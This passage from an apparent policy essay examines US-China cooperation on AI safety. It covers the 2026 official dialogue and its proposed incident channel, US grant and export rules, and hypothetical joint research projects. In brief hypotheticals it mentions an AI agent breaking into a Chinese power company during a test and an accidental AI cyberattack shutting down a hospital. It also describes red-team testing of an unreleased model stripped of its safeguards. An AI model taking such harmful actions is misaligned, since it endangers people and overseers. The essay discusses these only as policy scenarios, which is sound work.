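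Li argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while official cooperation collapsed. He contrasts it with US-China climate cooperation, which relied on support from the two countries' leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew his support in his first term. The number of meetings on AI governance supports Li's argument, but these meetings have mostly produced statements, definitions and reviews, not joint experiments. Joint American and Chinese papers on AI as a whole have declined since 2019. The meetings therefore show that experts are still in contact, but provide little evidence of whether they still do technical work together.

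### The government dialogue

The official talks are newer. Trump and Xi agreed to them in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that officials held the first round in September as part of wider trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to UDN. The dialogue does not rely on the 1979 science agreement, which no longer covers AI.

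At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, CBS News reports. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which AI incidents would count or what each government would tell the other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue".

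On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to next exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said they should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*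 (2026).

Bessent was more specific about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but later refers only to a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the pledge would work.

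The exchange of testing methods may have come later. UDN reports that the next round of the dialogue was due on the 27th, apparently of November. The main press accounts of the summit were published before then, so they don't show whether the exchange took place.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need a threshold for telling each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

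If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would do that. A phone call might give the governments more time, but Chinese experts would probably want technical records, which could reveal how the agent worked.

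### Exceptions in the American rules

An American university gains no new permission to exchange testing methods even if the governments do so. The main exceptions in the US rules depend on publication, national security or an official's approval, and none is specific to safety research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced no exceptions to its ban.

A safety researcher could ask the Defense Department for a national security waiver, arguing that more reliable Chinese AI would also protect Americans. This is reasonable, but officials could reply that the same research would help the Chinese military. An agency may also treat safety work more leniently in its internal guidance or in individual cases.

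Three invented projects show how much depends on the details.

### A paper with a Tsinghua researcher

Suppose the professor in Ohio has an NSF grant. He and a colleague at Tsinghua University want to test whether chatbots give false medical advice in English and Mandarin. They plan to write the questions themselves, use models that anyone can download, and publish everything.

The project can probably go ahead if Tsinghua has not been listed, but the research security office would still have to check the colleague's other jobs. If she also worked one day a week for Baidu, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the NSF's ban could apply. If she has no such job, little else would stop the project. The fundamental research exclusion covers the results, and Chinese data law should not be a problem as long as the questions contain no patient records. The university might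 still refuse out of caution.

If the Defense Department then added Tsinghua to the Section 1286 list, the same project would fail the list check. The professor could not use his NSF grant, and a defence grant would need a waiver. He could continue with private money, but he would have to keep NSF-funded computers and working hours out of the project. That is difficult if the same doctoral student works on both the project and the NSF grant.

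It would also be awkward if Tsinghua were listed halfway through the project. The paper might appear a year later with Tsinghua's name next to the NSF grant number, which would look like a breach even if the researchers had finished the work before the listing. The professor would be wise to keep dated drafts.

The listing would not make the medical questions more dangerous. Supporters of the lists can reply that the danger comes from the partner, because a harmless first paper may lead to visits and more sensitive work. But the university could review any later project separately.

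If the White House's proposed grant rule became final as written, it would probably stop the project even without a listing, because Tsinghua is a public university.

### A joint test of a frontier model

Suppose the two scientists want to find out whether an American company's unreleased model can plan a cyberattack. They need a version without its usual safeguards and would like to examine the weights.

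This project would probably stop when the researchers asked the company for access. The company does not have to admit outside researchers, and admitting one from Tsinghua would risk exposing its trade secrets and perhaps a congressional investigation.

If the company agreed, export law would be the next obstacle. The fundamental research exclusion would cover the results the scientists meant to publish, but not the confidential model they started with. If the export rules controlled the weights or the technical documents, the company would need a licence before the Tsinghua researcher could see them, even if she were in Ohio. Officials seem unlikely to approve a licence for a test that involves looking for better ways to plan cyberattacks.

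The company could keep the weights on its own computers and let her send questions from Beijing. But according to AsiaOne, on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. The new rules may not apply to her, because a person who only types questions into a model does not control the chips as a company renting them does. A cautious company would still want a lawyer to confirm this.

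The test would be much easier with an open Chinese model. The professor could download one of Moonshot's Kimi models and test it in Ohio without anyone's permission. A closed Chinese model would raise the same problems in reverse, and China's draft export controls might require the developer to get a licence before sending its weights abroad.

The scientists could also redesign the project by writing the test questions together, on a less dangerous subject, and each running them on models from their own country. No confidential model would then cross the border, and the project would be legally much closer to the medical paper. But each side would have to trust the other's reported scores, because a company could quietly leave out its worst ones. A way to verify the scores might eventually solve this.

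### A workshop in Singapore

Suppose a university in Singapore invites ten Americans, ten Chinese and a few others to discuss which AI incidents countries should report to each other. They will use invented cases and publish their conclusions.

Export law should not stop this workshop, because nobody needs to bring controlled technology. The difficulty for the Americans is funding. If the Ohio professor charges his flight to an NSF grant and one of the Chinese participants works for a listed university, his administrators must decide whether a workshop counts as collaboration. The NSF has not defined the term, so the administrators may refuse to approve the expense. The professor could avoid the problem by asking a private foundation to pay, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue does. The White House's proposed rule would make grant money even harder to use.

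The Chinese participants may have more trouble attending because many would need approval to travel. The workshop could then lose the company engineers who have dealt with real incidents. It could still go ahead with academics and former officials, but they would know less about what a company can find out in the first hours of an incident.

Invented cases are important because real ones may be hard to share. If a Chinese engineer brought records of a real failure at a power company, China might treat them as "important data" or as material affecting national security. American companies would also be reluctant to discuss unpublished weaknesses in their products. The participants could probably agree on a definition using invented cases, but they would not learn whether it worked in practice.

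### A written exemption

The simplest remedy would be for the agencies to exempt some safety research in writing. The NSF created its ban with a letter to researchers and could probably add an exemption the same way. The Defense Department's ban on grants rests on a statute, so officials might have to use waivers or ask Congress to change the law. With a written exemption, a university lawyer who now worries about the meaning of "collaboration" could quickly approve the medical paper.

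The security objection is that almost any AI research can be described as safety research, including work that would help an army. Scientists would have an incentive to put "safety" in the titles of their papers.

An agency could answer this by defining the exempt activities instead of using the word "safety". For example, it could exempt work that uses only public models and data, that the researchers intend to publish, and that does not involve weapons or cyberattacks. This would allow the medical paper and the workshop but not the test of the unreleased model. Some fear would remain, since Georgia Tech's graphene project passed legal reviews and still drew a letter from Congress. But a university could defend itself more easily if the funding agency had expressly allowed the work.

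### A licence for named topics

An exemption this narrow would leave out some of the most useful projects, such as designing a meter that counts the operations in a training run. The government could allow these projects by approving named topics and licensing individual teams to work on them. Officials could then check who was taking part and what equipment they would use, which they cannot do with a list of institutions.

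The House bill on federal research awards, still in committee, includes a waiver for work that could not reasonably succeed without the foreign partner, which could be a model for joint safety research. Developing a computing meter fits that condition unusually well because both governments have to trust the meter.

A licensed project may drift from its approved purpose. Engineers who start with a meter may end up discussing how to make the chips run faster. The government can reduce this risk by licensing specific tasks, requiring the team to report changes and reviewing the licence every year. Delay is harder to fix. AI changes so fast that a licence may be nearly useless if it takes nine months to arrive, so the government would need enough technical staff to decide on applications by a deadline.

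### Government institutes as the only channel

The governments could instead leave joint safety work to their own institutes. Officials could choose the staff, approve their statements in advance and protect classified information. Triolo suggests that existing safety institutions could staff the incident channel. They could also handle the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described.

Government experts may know more secrets than a university professor, so a careless answer from one of them could do more harm. But they are also trained in what to withhold, and their managers can end a conversation that goes too far. For tests involving biological weapons or power grids, relying on this training and supervision seems safer than relying on a professor's judgement.

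If government institutes were the only channel, though, an espionage accusation like the one that halted the nuclear laboratories' work with China in 1999 could end all contact on AI safety. It is also unclear who would represent China, because its safety network is a coalition of universities and agencies rather than a single institute.

### A third country as host

Singapore hosted the conference behind the Singapore Consensus in April 2025, and researchers from both the United States and China were willing to attend. When a neutral country hosts, participants don't need an American or Chinese visa, and the host can choose topics that neither government would want to propose first. Li suggests going further and using joint projects to help countries in South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America manage AI risks.

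The security objection is strong. Chinese scientists would learn the same things in Singapore as in Ohio, and American export law still applies to controlled technology when someone takes it abroad. Researchers could also use a third country to get around the rules.

Supporters can reply that the host should only hold meetings whose content the participants could publish anyway. That answers the objection for the workshop, but supporters could then no longer claim that moving a project abroad makes sensitive work possible. Singapore can help with visas and diplomacy, but the American participants would still need a legal source of money.

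### Relying on open publication

Scientists could also work separately and publish what they find, which requires no export licence for ordinary research in the United States. The medical test could become two papers, one from Ohio and one from Beijing, each using the other's questions. If either group found a flaw in a popular open model, the model's developers would learn of it wherever they were.

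However, scientists cannot control who reads their published papers. A paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards would help a criminal as much as a Chinese safety researcher. Authors can warn the developer before publishing and leave out the dangerous details, as computer security researchers often do. This works for a single flaw but less well for tests of a model's weapons knowledge, where the dangerous details may be most of the result.

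It would also be a poor way to develop a computing meter, because each side needs to question the other's choices before the design is finished, and the next paper could take a year.

The restrictions would probably work best with a written exemption for publishable work and licences for the harder topics. Harmless projects would then not need a licence, so licensing staff would have more time for the few that need careful review.

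### Are official talks enough?

Some people in Washington may see little need for these remedies because the two governments are already talking. Unlike professors, governments can order companies to report incidents, use classified information and make military commitments. Academic ties might add little benefit while giving China more chances to learn from American research.

Official talks have a security benefit too. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that they give Washington "visibility" into China's successes and failures in AI. According to Chow, she also mentioned learning about Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may persuade Americans who distrust the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say less. Li's call for Washington to treat Track 2 dialogues as "intelligence,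 not concession" has the same problem.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the talks may not get much further than September's limited results, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, VOA reports. If he is right about the limits of the talks, academic contact might help continue work that governments cannot agree on, or it might meet the same political resistance.

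Others argue that official talks depend on experts who already know one another. When someone in Beijing claims that an intrusion was an accident, an American engineer who has worked with that person can better judge whether the explanation is plausible. Siegfried Hecker's experience with Russian nuclear scientists supports this, because joint basic research led to work on more sensitive problems. But the governments also wanted that work, so it does not show that friendships alone would have been enough.

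Li says the scientists in the International Dialogues also advise their governments on AI policy. If so, what they learn from each other could reach officials quickly. But he also writes that the Americans who attend unofficial dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI are largely separate groups. The link between the dialogues and policymakers therefore seems weaker in Washington than his first claim suggests. In China, the experts are closer to the government, but Western colleagues may wonder whether they are giving their own opinions.

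How much governments need academic ties depends on what they want to do. Officials can run an alert channel without such ties if both sides have competent technical staff on duty. Exchanging testing methods requires people who have used them, many of whom work at universities and companies. Designing a verification mechanism would require even closer cooperation.

Li suggests appointing people to carry ideas from the unofficial dialogues to the American and Chinese standards bodies, and recruiting more government staff from the dialogues' participants. Either would help officials use existing relationships. But an American who wants a government career may avoid Chinese colleagues if she thinks this will later count against her, so the government would also have to say which contacts it considers acceptable.
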